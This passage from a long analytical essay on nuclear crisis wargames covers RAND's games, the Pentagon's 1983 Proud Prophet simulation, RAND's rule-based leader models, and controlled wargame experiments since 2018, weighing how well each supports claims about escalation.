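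A scenario that starts from a lasting quarrel has a believable opening, but its later events may still be unlikely. The method will also miss crises that nobody would expect from reading the newspapers. Averch and Lavin quote Kennedy as saying after the Cuban crisis that he did not think his government had expected Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba.

Jones conceded that such games were not a perfect way to decide what forces and weapons the country would need. But he could think of worse methods, such as fighting the last war again, and he knew of no other in which he had even this "limited amount of confidence". Levine could have agreed with all of that and still denied that a game's result was evidence. By 1985 Jones was writing that free-form games reflect their designer's point of view to an unusual degree. He also thanked the colleagues who had refused to take part, because their distrust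 had constantly reminded him of the method's limits.

Schelling's replies defend games as a way to study how two sides interact, a more modest claim than saying games can predict a crisis. Levine conceded less, and A Horse of Peas describes him as simply wanting researchers to abandon gaming. His warning about wording, however, implies that a careful author could avoid at least one of the dangers of gaming.

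### Finding hypotheses and testing them

Much of the disagreement depends on whether researchers want to find a hypothesis or test one. A game can help them find one by suggesting something analysts had not considered. One play can be enough, because the idea still has to pass a separate check. To test a hypothesis, researchers need to know beforehand which result would count against it and to make comparisons in which little else changes. Averch and Lavin claimed only the first use for their games, which were to produce hypotheses "to be tested by other forms of analysis".

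Their three games could not have shown whether restricted communication caused Blue's large jumps, because the designers changed the crisis, the timetable and the organisation of the teams, all three between each game and the next. A test would have required similar players to face the same crisis many times, with private talks allowed in half of the games. Averch and Lavin did propose letting members of the two teams meet while Control listened, but their aim was to make the game richer.

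Jones later explained that such comparisons are difficult because people who play a series of games learn from one to the next, while new players bring different ideas about the problem. He thought researchers could still usefully check whether a proposed measure held up across several games.

RAND nevertheless used games to choose between hypotheses. Kahan, Lawrence and colleagues (1987), including Jones, played two games for *Testing the Effects of Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in a Crisis*. These measures are agreements meant to reduce suspicion, for example by requiring notice of military exercises. The games were meant to help establish whether the measures would improve decisions in a crisis, make no difference or do harm. Two games can illustrate how each outcome might happen, but they are too few to show which is most likely.

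For *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) wanted a system for recording the play and a design that let them change important variables and rerun the game. They noted that traditional political-military games did not usually meet these requirements. Since 2018, researchers have run larger sets of games that differ in one condition.

A game can be repeated and still be unsound. Robert Rubel of the US Naval War College wrote in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that the field had no accepted criteria for judging whether a game was fatally flawed, and that organisational politics too often decided the question.

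Researchers can also use historical records to test a hypothesis from a game. To check the pattern in Averch and Lavin's games, a historian could look for real crises in which one government matched another's small moves, and find out what the second government concluded. If its officials took the matching as proof of determination when a less determined opponent would probably have done the same, they made the Blue teams' mistake.

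## Proud Prophet, 1983

In June 1983 the Pentagon ran Proud Prophet, a far larger simulation of a war in Europe than RAND's in 1964. It used real war plans, and the secretary of defense secretly made Blue's final decisions. The game ended in all-out nuclear war. The government has blacked out the course of play in the after-action report, so the public story depends on the recollections of a few participants. This makes the game weaker evidence than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that a nuclear war cannot stay limited.

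### What a limited strike was supposed to do

NATO's doctrine of flexible response, set out in a 1967 document called MC 14/3, had three stages. The first was direct defence, in which NATO would try to defeat an attack at the level of violence the attacker had chosen. If that failed, it would turn to deliberate escalation and raise the violence in steps it hoped to control. It might open another front, explode a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, or strike a few military targets. The last stage was general nuclear response, meaning "massive nuclear strikes against the total nuclear threat", other military targets and, if required, cities and industry.

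Deliberate escalation relied on a prediction that Soviet leaders would recognise a small strike as small, believe that NATO was ready to stop, and prefer a ceasefire to fighting on. Like Kahn's ladder, the doctrine gave governments places to pause, but a pause could end the war only if both sides observed it. NATO's planners also assumed that the alliance's governments would authorise a strike in time, although those governments had kept the authorisation procedure vague to avoid exposing their disagreements.

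When Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, officials and outside experts were offering rival strategies for countering the Soviet military build-up. Some wanted demonstration shots or limited strikes, and others wanted to kill the Soviet leadership at the start of a war. Another proposal was launch on warning, which means firing missiles as soon as sensors detect an incoming attack. Strategists also argued over whether the United States should prepare to fight a nuclear war lasting weeks or months. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* reports that almost everyone in this argument knew he was "groping in the dark", and that the two sides did not split along party lines or between soldiers and civilians.

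Before Proud Prophet, NATO exercises had given governments an idea of how many people a nuclear war might kill, but not of whether leaders would stop it after the first few strikes. From 20 to 27 June 1955, about three thousand aircraft took part in Carte Blanche, an exercise in which NATO air forces fought each other, according to C&E Museum's *1 Air Division*. The National Interest's *A War Game Was NATO's First Glimpse Into How a Nuclear War* puts the simulated toll in Germany at 1.7 million dead and 3.5 million wounded, and describes the shock this caused in West Germany. Blackwell (2020), in *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance*, gives much lower figures of 33 bombs and a million dead and wounded, but most histories count 335 bombs. Another exercise, Side Step, raised the problem of refugees in 1959, according to University of Toronto Libraries' *Exercise Sidestep, 1959*.

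### How the Pentagon built the game

One of the most detailed public accounts is War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, a 2026 article by Frank Jones, a retired Pentagon official who taught at the US Army War College. (He is not the William Jones who designed RAND's games.) His article relies on Phillip Karber, a defence analyst who helped create and run Proud Prophet; Paul Bracken, a political scientist who served as its "chronicler"; and William Langewiesche, a journalist who wrote about it decades later in The New York Times.

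The idea came from Thomas Schelling. He had wanted to hold a superpower crisis exercise under President Kennedy, but Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, opposed it. In November 1981 Schelling met Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. He proposed a game, in which both men would take part, to test the existing war plans, especially those for defending NATO, under the stress of a crisis.

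Weinberger agreed but wanted to keep his part secret. The players might play differently if they knew he was making the decisions, and if the press found out, the Soviet Union would learn about the game at a time of high tension. Karber therefore stood in for him, and Ray Sitton, a retired Air Force general, stood in for General John Vessey, who had become chairman by the time of the game. The other players dealt with the stand-ins, while Weinberger and Vessey made the final decisions.

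Preparation took a year and a half. Karber's centre at the National Defense University developed scenarios and rules, ran a test, and held a separate game on mobilising industry for war. The fighting phase began on 13 June 1983 and ran around the clock for twelve days spread over seven weeks. The more than 200 participants came from the armed services, the military commands, the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department.

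Blue followed MC 14/3 and a modified version of the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war. Red consisted mainly of Defense Department staff and intelligence analysts, who used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Schelling directed Control.

Computer models decided the outcome of the fighting, so Control did not have to judge every battle. This made Proud Prophet partly a free-form game and partly a set of formal models. When Blue's front began to give way, the players were reacting to the models' estimate of how well NATO's divisions would fight. If the models underrated those divisions, they pushed Blue towards nuclear weapons too soon.

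Few games have had such senior players. Weinberger was one step below the president and was responsible for the plans the game tested. But he did not have the authority he exercised in the game, because only the president could order a nuclear attack.

### From a germ attack to general war

Karber and Langewiesche both say that the war began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to work out who was responsible. It then put its forces on the defensive along the whole West German border, and soon afterwards the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies attacked.

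War Room describes the next steps without crediting each one to a particular witness. NATO's line held at first, although its position in the north, near the Dutch and Belgian border, was weak. Red used chemical weapons against NATO's air bases so that fewer aircraft could attack Red's tanks. When Red's forces began to break through, Weinberger authorised the use of a limited number of low-yield nuclear artillery shells, which moved NATO from direct defence to deliberate escalation.

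Red responded with its own nuclear strikes, aiming to stop reinforcements from reaching the front. The front then stabilised. Blue had stopped the breakthrough and both sides had shown that they would use nuclear weapons, which was the situation the doctrine was designed to produce. But both sides escalated to longer-range weapons, which wrecked ports, bridges and other infrastructure across Western and Central Europe, especially in Poland.

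The two sides used a hotline to explain what they were doing, but neither trusted the other. They escalated to strategic nuclear strikes on military targets such as the Soviet naval base at Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad. The strikes also damaged nearby cities. The war spread to Hawaii, Alaska and America's allies in Asia. With Western Europe and Poland in ruins, Weinberger ordered the general nuclear response.

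Bracken describes a different ending in his 2012 book *The Second Nuclear Age*. In his account, NATO launched limited strikes to make Soviet leaders come to their senses and accept a ceasefire. But the Red team saw the strikes as an attack on the Soviet nation and its honour, and fired an enormous salvo at the United States, which retaliated. Karber also says the Soviets responded to the limited strikes with massive retaliation.

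These versions are hard to reconcile. In War Room's account, Red matched Blue's artillery shells, both sides escalated together, and Blue ordered the last and largest attack. In Bracken's, it was Red that jumped to all-out war. War Room contains both versions, since it says Red replied in kind and later quotes Karber on massive retaliation. Perhaps Karber was describing Red's response to a later round of strikes. War Room also says the European part of the Soviet Union was untouched before the final exchange, although Baltiysk and Kaliningrad were both in that part of the country.

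Where the doctrine failed depends on which side made the final escalation. If Red answered a few artillery shells with an all-out attack, the doctrine was badly wrong about how an opponent would see a limited strike. If Red only matched each step and Blue ordered the final attack, Proud Prophet looks more like RAND's 1964 games. In that case, the doctrine's prediction about Red was only partly wrong, and much of the harm came from Blue following the doctrine's instructions.

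### Why a small strike might not look small

In either version, Red did not respond as deliberate escalation required. Blue meant its first nuclear strike to show that it would use nuclear weapons if it had to and that it would stop if Red did. After the shells exploded, Red had no reason to doubt that Blue would use nuclear weapons. Blue's offer to stop if Red did was much harder to believe, because a government about to launch an all-out attack might also begin with a few shells and a reassuring call on the hotline.

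A small calculation makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose Blue is either restrained, and will stop if Red stops, or preparing to attack with everything it has. Red starts with a belief of 0.2 that an all-out attack is coming. It then looks for signs of restraint, such as bombers staying on the ground. If these signs are clear, Red sees them with probability 0.9 when Blue is restrained and with probability 0.1 when it isn't. Once Red has seen them, its belief in an all-out attack falls to

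(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 0.03.

Now suppose the signs are ambiguous, and Red is as likely to see them from one kind of Blue as from the other, with probability 0.5 in each case. Its belief becomes

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2.

Red has received the signal and learned nothing from it. Blue knows that it is restrained, so it may assume that Red's belief has dropped to 0.03 when it is still at 0.2. Veconlab's *Signaling Game*, a teaching page, explains that in game theory, types of sender separate when their signals reveal which type they are, and pool when both types send the same signal. The hotline messages in Proud Prophet look like pooling, because a restrained Blue would say that it wanted to stop, and so would a Blue that wanted Red to wait while it prepared its missiles.

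The strike itself is evidence too, and it may point the wrong way. If a Blue preparing an all-out attack is twice as likely to fire nuclear shells as a restrained one, Red's belief rises from 0.2 to

(0.2 × 2) ÷ (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.33.

Whether this leads to disaster depends on Red's critical risk. In the invented example of vulnerable American missiles in Europe, the Soviet critical risk was 0.25. A Red with the same critical risk would wait at a risk of 0.03 or 0.2 and attack at 0.33. So a strike intended to end the war could persuade Red to launch everything. To avoid this, Blue would need to pair the strike with an action that Red could observe in the middle of a war, and that Blue would hardly ever take if it were about to launch an all-out attack.

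Under this explanation, the doctrine failed because it was missing a process, namely how the opponent interprets a move. But Red may have understood Blue and still preferred to fight. In the War Room sequence, Red's first nuclear strikes had a military purpose, to keep reinforcements away from the front. If Red thought it could still win in Europe, it would have had little reason to accept a ceasefire, however clear Blue's restraint was. In that case, the doctrine made a false assumption about what the opponent would choose, and better signals would not have helped.

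Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what the Red players said to each other after the first shells landed. Bracken's report that they saw an attack on their nation and its honour supports the misreading explanation, but it is one observer's summary of a team's reasons, written almost thirty years later.

### Evidence from real exercises

War Room concludes that the American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. But the Red players were American too, and their plans came from American intelligence, so the knowledge that Blue lacked was already available in the Pentagon.

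Blackwell's study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, supports this. He looked at more than two hundred land-based nuclear exercises that the United States and the Soviet Union held between 1950 and 1990. The Warsaw Pact used nuclear weapons in every one of its exercises that American intelligence observed in the 1960s, usually within the first two days of fighting. Soviet scripts typically had NATO decide to use nuclear weapons and Soviet forces strike before it could. Some American analysts still persuaded themselves that the Soviets would not do this in a real war.

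These exercises give an independent reason to doubt that a limited strike would have produced a ceasefire. Soviet officers were training to launch a very large attack when NATO prepared to use a few nuclear weapons. If War Room has the order of events right, the Red team in Proud Prophet waited longer than the Soviet scripts called for, since it used chemical weapons but held back its nuclear weapons until NATO had used its own.

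But the exercises are imperfect evidence about 1983. Blackwell notes that by 1982 both sides' large exercises were almost entirely conventional and that nuclear training had moved to less visible events. A plan also doesn't show what a leader would do when asked to approve it. A former Soviet general recalled that at the end of a 1972 exercise, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked his defence minister several times to assure him that it was only an exercise.

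Blackwell also found that each side watched the other's exercises and misjudged its capabilities and intentions. Soviet planners expected a war in Europe to go nuclear quickly, partly because they regularly saw this happen in NATO's exercises. Deliberate escalation depended on them seeing a small nuclear strike as an invitation to stop, but NATO's exercises had led them to see it as the start of something larger. This is an inference from general patterns, because no records allow a comparison of what one side meant to convey in each exercise with what the other understood.

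Frank Jones writes that Proud Prophet's outcome was "not an aberration". He cites games from 2004 and 2018 that ended similarly, and recent games about a Taiwan war in which escalation remained a danger. It would be just as easy to list games that stayed below the nuclear threshold, starting with Schelling's Berlin games and the Pentagon's DETEX. Comparing the situations the players faced would be more useful. In Proud Prophet, Blue was losing a large conventional war, and its instructions included nuclear weapons as the next step. The Berlin players usually faced a confrontation they could still back out of.

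Blue's players were instructed to test the existing plans, so they had a reason to follow them even if they would have hesitated in a real war. Weinberger's orders show where NATO's doctrine led when carried out against this Red team, but they are weaker evidence that he would have given the same orders with real weapons.

### What the record can support

The Pentagon has released the after-action report but blacked out the course of play. The report describes its conclusions as tentative, but most retellings omit this. According to War Room, the released version does not give the findings or their "real world implications".

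Karber helped design the game and played a central part in it, and the interview that War Room relies on took place in 2022, 39 years later. Langewiesche was not a player, so his article depends on documents and participants' accounts, and where he and Karber agree, they may not be independent. Bracken is the best placed of the three because he was there to record what happened, but he also wrote as an advocate of gaming.

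*Game Changer*, the opening chapter of Bracken's book, sets out his view that games are harder to rig than official studies and that players' emotions make them more realistic. He adds that official write-ups often water down the most penetrating insights because participants return to their bureaucratic roles, which would be a good reason to trust a chronicler over an after-action report. But the same chapter describes in vivid detail a crisis over a nuclear-armed Iran, which he calls a "generic synthesis of several games". He does not say that he treated Proud Prophet this way, but his willingness to combine games is a reason to look for a second source before relying on any detail of his account.

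The figure of half a billion dead comes from Bracken, who writes that this many people died in the initial exchanges and that at least as many more would have died later from radiation and starvation. War Room repeats only the first number. NATO and the Warsaw Pact countries together had roughly a billion people in 1983, so the initial exchanges would have killed the equivalent of about half of them.

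It is difficult to check whether that total is plausible. History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified* reports that a February 1982 briefing for Reagan predicted up to 80 million American losses after a Soviet attack. If American deaths in the game were similar, more than 400 million people would have died elsewhere. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents, says that official fatality estimates from the 1980s and later remain unavailable. In any case, the total would have come from assumptions about targets, weapons and fallout. It is a measure of how terrible the war would have been and doesn't help explain why the players failed to stop it.

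In War Room, Frank Jones also quotes the after-action report as saying that what one side believes are "simple and clear signals" are hard for the other to understand, "even in a game". This would be the most important sentence in the released text, because it would be an official finding about the assumption on which deliberate escalation relied. But Jones does not say where in the report it appears, and he says elsewhere in the article that the redacted version doesn't provide the findings. Until someone finds the page, it is safer to treat the sentence as something Jones attributes to the report. Schelling's Berlin games are better evidence for the claim.

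Some popular accounts misdescribe how the game was played. *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end*, a post on the blog a sibilant intake of breath, quotes an account in which Weinberger and Vessey discussed different scenarios by telephone each day, including wars with and without NATO and one in which the United States struck first. War Room describes one continuous war. If many different scenarios had all ended in catastrophe, that would be considerable evidence that the result did not depend on the opening moves. The outcome of a single war may have depended on how it began, in this case with a germ attack on Bonn and a breakthrough on NATO's northern front.

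### Did the game change American policy?

Bracken says that Weinberger and Vessey immediately rejected many of the proposed strategies, including launch on warning and early use of nuclear weapons, as irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do. Bracken has also said that Weinberger mainly learned that the United States was "woefully unprepared" for a crisis because its officials did not understand how one would develop. A game may well have taught him this, since he had given the orders himself and few briefings could have shown him so plainly where they led.

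Proud Prophet cannot have been what first persuaded Reagan that a nuclear war was unwinnable, and his thinking had other sources. The 1982 briefing took place sixteen months before the game, on the eve of a major nuclear command exercise called Ivy League 82. That April, Reagan said in a radio address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The game may have made his secretary of defense more sympathetic to this view, but that would not by itself have changed policy.

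After the game, from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83, and some Soviet officials may have feared that it was cover for a real attack. A secret review by the president's intelligence advisers, obtained by the National Security Archive (2015), concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Historians still disagree about how serious the danger was, and the CIA played it down in 1984. But if American policy became more cautious after 1983, Able Archer is at least as likely a cause as Proud Prophet, which very few people knew about.

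Able Archer also shows how little NATO's practice had changed. Five months after Proud Prophet, NATO staffs were still rehearsing the procedure for nuclear use, and the exercise ended once they had carried it out. An after-action report from the American bomber command, which the National Security Archive published, says that NATO's supreme commander had decided beforehand "to reduce the level of nuclear exchange". Proud Prophet may have influenced that decision, but he could equally have been worried about Soviet eavesdroppers or about politics in Europe, where NATO was about to deploy new American missiles despite large protests.

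NATO's doctrine outlasted the game as well. In May 1986 the Federation of American Scientists still described circumstances in which NATO might use nuclear weapons first, and a conflict between military plans for fast, efficient use and political leaders' wish to keep absolute control. MC 14/3 stayed in force until the end of the Cold War. American war plans also kept an option to launch missiles while under attack, which is close to launch on warning, one of the ideas Weinberger is supposed to have rejected. He may have refused to base American strategy on it and still left the option in the plans. An order from his office changing a plan and citing the game would be much better evidence of the game's influence than the memories of the people who ran it.

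## RAND's attempts to put human decisions into models, 1979–1991

By the time the Pentagon held the Proud Prophet wargame in 1983, RAND had spent about three years building a simulation in which rule-based computer programs stood in for American and Soviet leaders. Because programs made the decisions, an analyst could change one assumption and run the war again. Nobody could rerun Proud Prophet to find out whether a different opening or a calmer Red team would have changed its ending. RAND later used the same kind of rules to study why a leader might launch a nuclear first strike. This work made decisions much easier to repeat and examine, but there is little evidence that it predicted what people would do.

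### Why RAND automated the players

In 1979 the Pentagon asked for better ways to analyse nuclear strategy. As Davis and Winnefeld explain in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (1983), models of nuclear exchanges were fast and clear but usually covered a single stereotyped missile duel. They left out allies, the war leading up to it, and the differences between Soviet and American thinking. Games with human teams included all of this, but they were slow and covered one scenario each, and nobody could reproduce them. Players also lost interest after a few repetitions.

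RAND set up the Strategy Assessment Center to combine the two methods, and work began in April 1980. William Jones, who had designed the 1964 crisis games, helped develop the idea of automated players. The staff also included a Robert Levine, presumably the man who had argued against crisis games in 1964.

The new project tried to capture experts' intuition in rules before play began, whereas RAND's mathematicians had hoped in 1954 to keep it out of play. Levin and Builder (1982) explain in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis* that with machine players, the reasons for each action would be explicit, so people could debate them.

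Where experts disagreed, RAND wrote alternative sets of rules. It called the Soviet versions "Ivans" and the American versions "Sams". If the United States put its forces on alert worldwide, an adventurous Ivan might treat this as timidity and press on, while a cautious one might change its plans. Other programs modeled whether third countries would offer bases or join the war, and calculated the results of combat. People could still take over any side.

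Davis and Winnefeld describe an early trial that shows the method's appeal. Analysts ran five versions of a war that began with a Soviet move against Iran. In the first, the fighting spread to Europe and ended in nuclear war between the superpowers. In another, they changed the posture of American forces, and the troops arrived so quickly that the Soviet program called off the operation. The other three runs ended with Iran divided. These used a different version of Sam, the program that played the American side, or changed the behaviour of third countries.

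Human teams would probably have had time to play only one of these wars, and might have come to think its ending was the likely one, as Levine had feared in 1964. The five runs show which assumptions made a difference under RAND's rules, but not which ending was likely. The runs were not fully automatic, because the early system needed four or five operators to correct errors, do some of the calculations and sometimes write new rules during play.

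### How a program chose a war plan

*A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) describes a prototype computer model of a Soviet leader, called Ivan K, that made each decision in several steps.

The program first graded the situation. In a battlefield nuclear war in Europe, it recorded that Ivan K had met his goals only if his troops had taken enough ground and he had at least a 2-to-1 advantage in nuclear forces there. If that ratio fell to 0.65, the program recorded serious losses, however well the troops were doing. Other rules graded his prospects, the risks, and any warning that NATO was about to escalate.

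The program then updated Ivan K's image of his opponent, Blue, choosing from six that RAND had written. Blue 1 was slow and indecisive and would not escalate. Blue 3 would follow NATO's plans all the way to a full nuclear attack, and Blue 6 might strike first at almost any level of war. If Ivan K began with Blue 1 and was fighting a conventional war in Europe, the program switched to Blue 3 when he had warning that NATO might use nuclear weapons there, and to Blue 6 when the warning pointed to something worse. After more than ten days without any warning, it returned to Blue 1.

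Using this image, the program decided whether to escalate, what to aim for and which strategy to follow. It then produced a ranked list of war plans and set limits on each, such as which commanders could use nuclear weapons.

Before carrying out the first plan, the program tested it in a game within the game, using Ivan K's image of Blue, which could be wrong. A plan might fail this test because the forces it needed were busy elsewhere, or because Blue would probably attack during the preparations. If a plan failed, the program tried the next one. It adopted the first plan that passed, without checking whether a later one was better.

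For example, if a cautious Ivan had invaded Iran and met American troops, it might first consider plans to escalate and win a quick conventional victory. If all of those plans failed the test, Ivan would probably end the war with some of its objectives achieved rather than widen it. If no plan of any kind passed, the program alerted a human operator.

These steps include how the opponent interprets a move, which exchange models and NATO's doctrine of deliberate escalation left out. If NATO dispersed its nuclear weapons only to protect them, Ivan K's rules might still count this as a warning and replace Blue 1 with Blue 3, and he would then expect an all-out attack.

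A program could misinterpret a move only if its rules allowed for that mistake. The Red and Blue programs could contain different information and wrong assumptions about each other, but the same group of analysts wrote both, so they were not the separate centres of decision that Schelling thought a game needed.

### From invented stories to rules for a first strike

Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, used this approach to ask why a leader might launch a large nuclear attack on an opponent's homeland. He invented nine short stories in which someone does so, drawing on history, fiction, strategic theory, wargames and conversations with people who planned and operated nuclear forces. He then looked for similar errors in psychological research and turned the stories into variables and rules.

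In one story, a submarine commander hears that his country is under attack and then loses contact. An enemy submarine is following him, so he fires his missiles at once, with his crew's agreement but against procedure. The attack on his country had been a small demonstration, and the loss of contact was an accident. His government learns what he has done, decides that all-out war is now unavoidable, and launches everything else.

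In another, a leader expects an attack at any moment and has no hope of winning or surviving. He strikes first because his communications keep failing and he wants to be certain of destroying the enemy. An exchange model might show that he would have plenty of missiles left to retaliate, but he fears that the order to fire them would not get through.

Davis wrote decision tables to show how a program could represent such reasoning. One table covers a mainstream leader who is at war but not yet desperate. It has three inputs: how much striking first would improve the country's chances of survival, how likely the enemy is to strike first, and how much waiting would weaken retaliation. If striking first would improve those chances only a little, the leader never does it, even when an enemy attack seems very likely. At most he prepares to launch his missiles once an attack is under way. He does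 strike first if it would improve the chances moderately, an enemy attack is very likely, and waiting would greatly weaken retaliation.

Davis thought that leaders at the time would rate the survival value very low, which is reassuring as long as they stay calm. In desperation, they might focus on the best possible result of striking first and the worst possible result of waiting. Ellsberg's formula for critical risk shows how much this could matter. Suppose a leader values peace at 0, striking first at −90 and being struck first at −100. His critical risk is 90 ÷ 100, or 0.9, so he waits unless he thinks the chance of an attack is above 90%. If desperation leads him to value striking first at −50, his critical risk falls to 0.5, even though neither side's forces have changed.

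The study's main conclusion about counting weapons was that two crises with identical arsenals can differ greatly in danger. The danger depends partly on whether leaders believe that total war is inevitable, that the enemy is about to strike, or that going second would be much worse than going first. Davis called these beliefs "dangerous ideas". The danger also depends on who can launch weapons if leaders lose contact with their forces.

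He still thought forces mattered, because vulnerable missiles or headquarters can make a dangerous idea true. He recommended protecting them, using games and briefings to prepare leaders for such reasoning, and giving the leaders' staff checklists to catch it in a crisis.

The stories are not evidence that leaders would behave this way, and Davis did not treat them as such. He quoted Schelling's later view that an idea from a game needs the same checking as an idea from a work of fiction. The best check he offered was Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941. Japanese leaders knew that the United States was much stronger and unlikely to surrender, but they had come to see war as inevitable.

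The Japanese case shows that a government can reason its way into a war it is unlikely to win. It is weaker evidence about nuclear war, because Japan's leaders did not expect to lose their cities within hours. Davis acknowledged that political leaders care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country, and that their advisers can restrain rash decisions.

### Crisis games that people could replay

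RAND also tried to make games with human players more useful for research. In *A Design for War Prevention Games*, Kahan, Jones and Darilek (1985) proposed a manual game based on a model of how wars grow out of crises. The model combined events inside each superpower with interactions between them, whereas the game of chicken treats each side as a single decision-maker. The designers wanted to use databases of evidence to refine hypotheses about preventing nuclear war. The paper only proposed the game, so it gave no results to compare with the model.

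Niblack and Kanter came closer to an experiment in 1990. They used a repeatable crisis simulation to find out whether games could test hypotheses about superpower crises as well as suggest them. The simulation produced tentative hypotheses and conclusions about how to use games in research, but it did not establish that any particular change makes a crisis more or less dangerous.

Ordinary games continued alongside the programs. RAND's *A Political-Military Game of Protracted Conventional War in Europe* (1990) describes a 1987 game about a long war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. One subject was whether using strategic nuclear weapons might restore deterrence despite the risk of escalation. The leader programs could address this question only with reasons that someone had already written into them.

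### Judgement inside the rules

Automation let analysts isolate a cause, at least within the simulation, by changing one rule and leaving the rest alone. In Averch and Lavin's 1964 games, several conditions had changed at once. The later system also logged the reasoning behind each decision.

The same approach let analysts vary Red's strategy, which most combat simulations fixed in advance. In *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents in the RAND Strategy Assessment*, Davis (1989) found that the choice of Red's strategy was critical in a simulated war in central Europe.

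But the people who wrote the rules still had to make many of the judgements that players and umpires make during a game. They had to decide how large an advantage Ivan K needed (2 to 1), which NATO actions counted as a warning, and which plan to try first. The programs used techniques from expert systems, which imitate people who are good at a task, but Davis and colleagues were reluctant to call them that because there were no real experts on superpower war to imitate. A rerun could show that the ending changed when Ivan K needed only a 1.5-to-1 advantage, but not which ratio a Soviet leader would have used.

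The programs could also choose only among plans that analysts had prepared, although their rules sometimes combined in unexpected ways. Human players can propose new plans, and so can the language models that researchers now use as players.

The rules also went out of date. Schwabe (1990), in *Roles and Phases in Superpower Deterrence and Escalation Control*, had planned to add new types of superpower behaviour to the leader models. After Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, he concluded that the models needed "significant augmentation" and that adding his ideas would not be especially useful. The programs made it easy to change one assumption at a time, but many of their assumptions had become wrong at once.

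There is little evidence that the models predicted human play. Davis and colleagues wanted them to perform about as well as experienced control teams, but by April 1986 RAND had not used the leader models in an applied study and had only planned rigorous comparisons with human decisions. RAND had held small seminars in which experienced people talked through similar crises. Davis and colleagues thought the prototypes captured much of what these people considered important, a judgement they described as "unabashedly subjective". Even if the prototypes considered the same issues as a human team, they could still make different decisions.

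Agreement with earlier wargames would not have been enough to validate RAND's models, because the rule-writers had used senior players' behaviour in wargames as one of their sources. A fairer test would have been to record a program's choices in a new crisis, then give the same crisis to several teams who had not seen those choices. Davis thought the models were better at illustrating how a leader might reason than at predicting what one would do, since a real decision could depend on the leader's health or on who had spoken to him last. He did not expect to validate them as physicists validate their models.

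## Repeated and controlled nuclear games since 2018

The officials in Pauly's 26 games were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, whereas Proud Prophet ended in general nuclear war. The games differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show why. There are at least six possible causes:

- Some games began with a crisis that both sides could still leave, and others put one side in a war it was losing.
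- In Proud Prophet, players had to follow war plans in which nuclear weapons were the next step.
- Players ranged from students to a secretary of defense.
- Some games felt more realistic than others.
- Control sometimes invented accidents or changed an ally's behaviour to keep a crisis going.
- Some games let the two sides communicate only through Control.

To separate these causes, researchers have to run the same game many times and change one condition. In *Next-generation wargames* (2018), Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues set out a method for this called the experimental wargame, which uses random assignment and control groups as laboratory experiments do.

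### A cyber weapon and the temptation to strike first

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports one of the largest such experiments, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of Our State, an invented nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour, Other State. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region and took over the region. In the second, it invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan using a list of sixteen possible actions.

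The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned that Other State had the same weapon to use against them. The third group was in both situations, and the fourth was in neither.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
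|---|---|---|
| Has the cyber weapon | 41% | 21% |
| Has the weapon and is vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
| Is vulnerable | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If the groups were about equal in size, that was about nine teams. If the cyber weapon had made no difference, all of those teams would have been in the group that had it less than once in 500 experiments.

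Ellsberg's formula for critical risk implies that both conditions should make a first strike more tempting. The cyber weapon makes striking first less dangerous, and vulnerability makes being struck first worse, because the victim may be unable to retaliate. The players behaved as the formula implies only when they had the weapon. In the second scenario, about half the players whose teams were vulnerable but had no weapon said the vulnerability had made them more restrained, and some explained that they doubted their own missiles would launch. The formula may still be right, because a government that might be unable to launch also has less to gain from trying to strike first, and an analyst who left that out would have the wrong payoffs.

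Vulnerability was still dangerous, because some teams responded to it by automating the decision to launch or delegating it to lower commanders. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Other State attacked only the command system. Such orders make accidental war more likely, but no accident could happen in this game because play stopped when a team handed in its plan.

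The rise from 0% to 9% suggests that the starting point matters, but teams faced the milder scenario first and may have grown bolder with practice. More surprisingly, 91% of the teams held back while a nuclear-armed enemy was invading their country. However, the game had no live opponent, so it measured only a team's first decision, and spirals like those in RAND's 1964 games could not develop. More than half of the players had at least fifteen years of professional experience, but the study did not examine whether senior players chose differently from students.

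### SIGNAL, a game without umpires

*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes another experiment, a rule-bound game without Control. Three players run invented countries, two of which have nuclear weapons, for five rounds. In each round, players place tokens where they might act and lay cards face down, carry out some of these actions, and then count their territory, resources and infrastructure. By the end of 2019, the designers had usable data from 32 board games and 447 online games.

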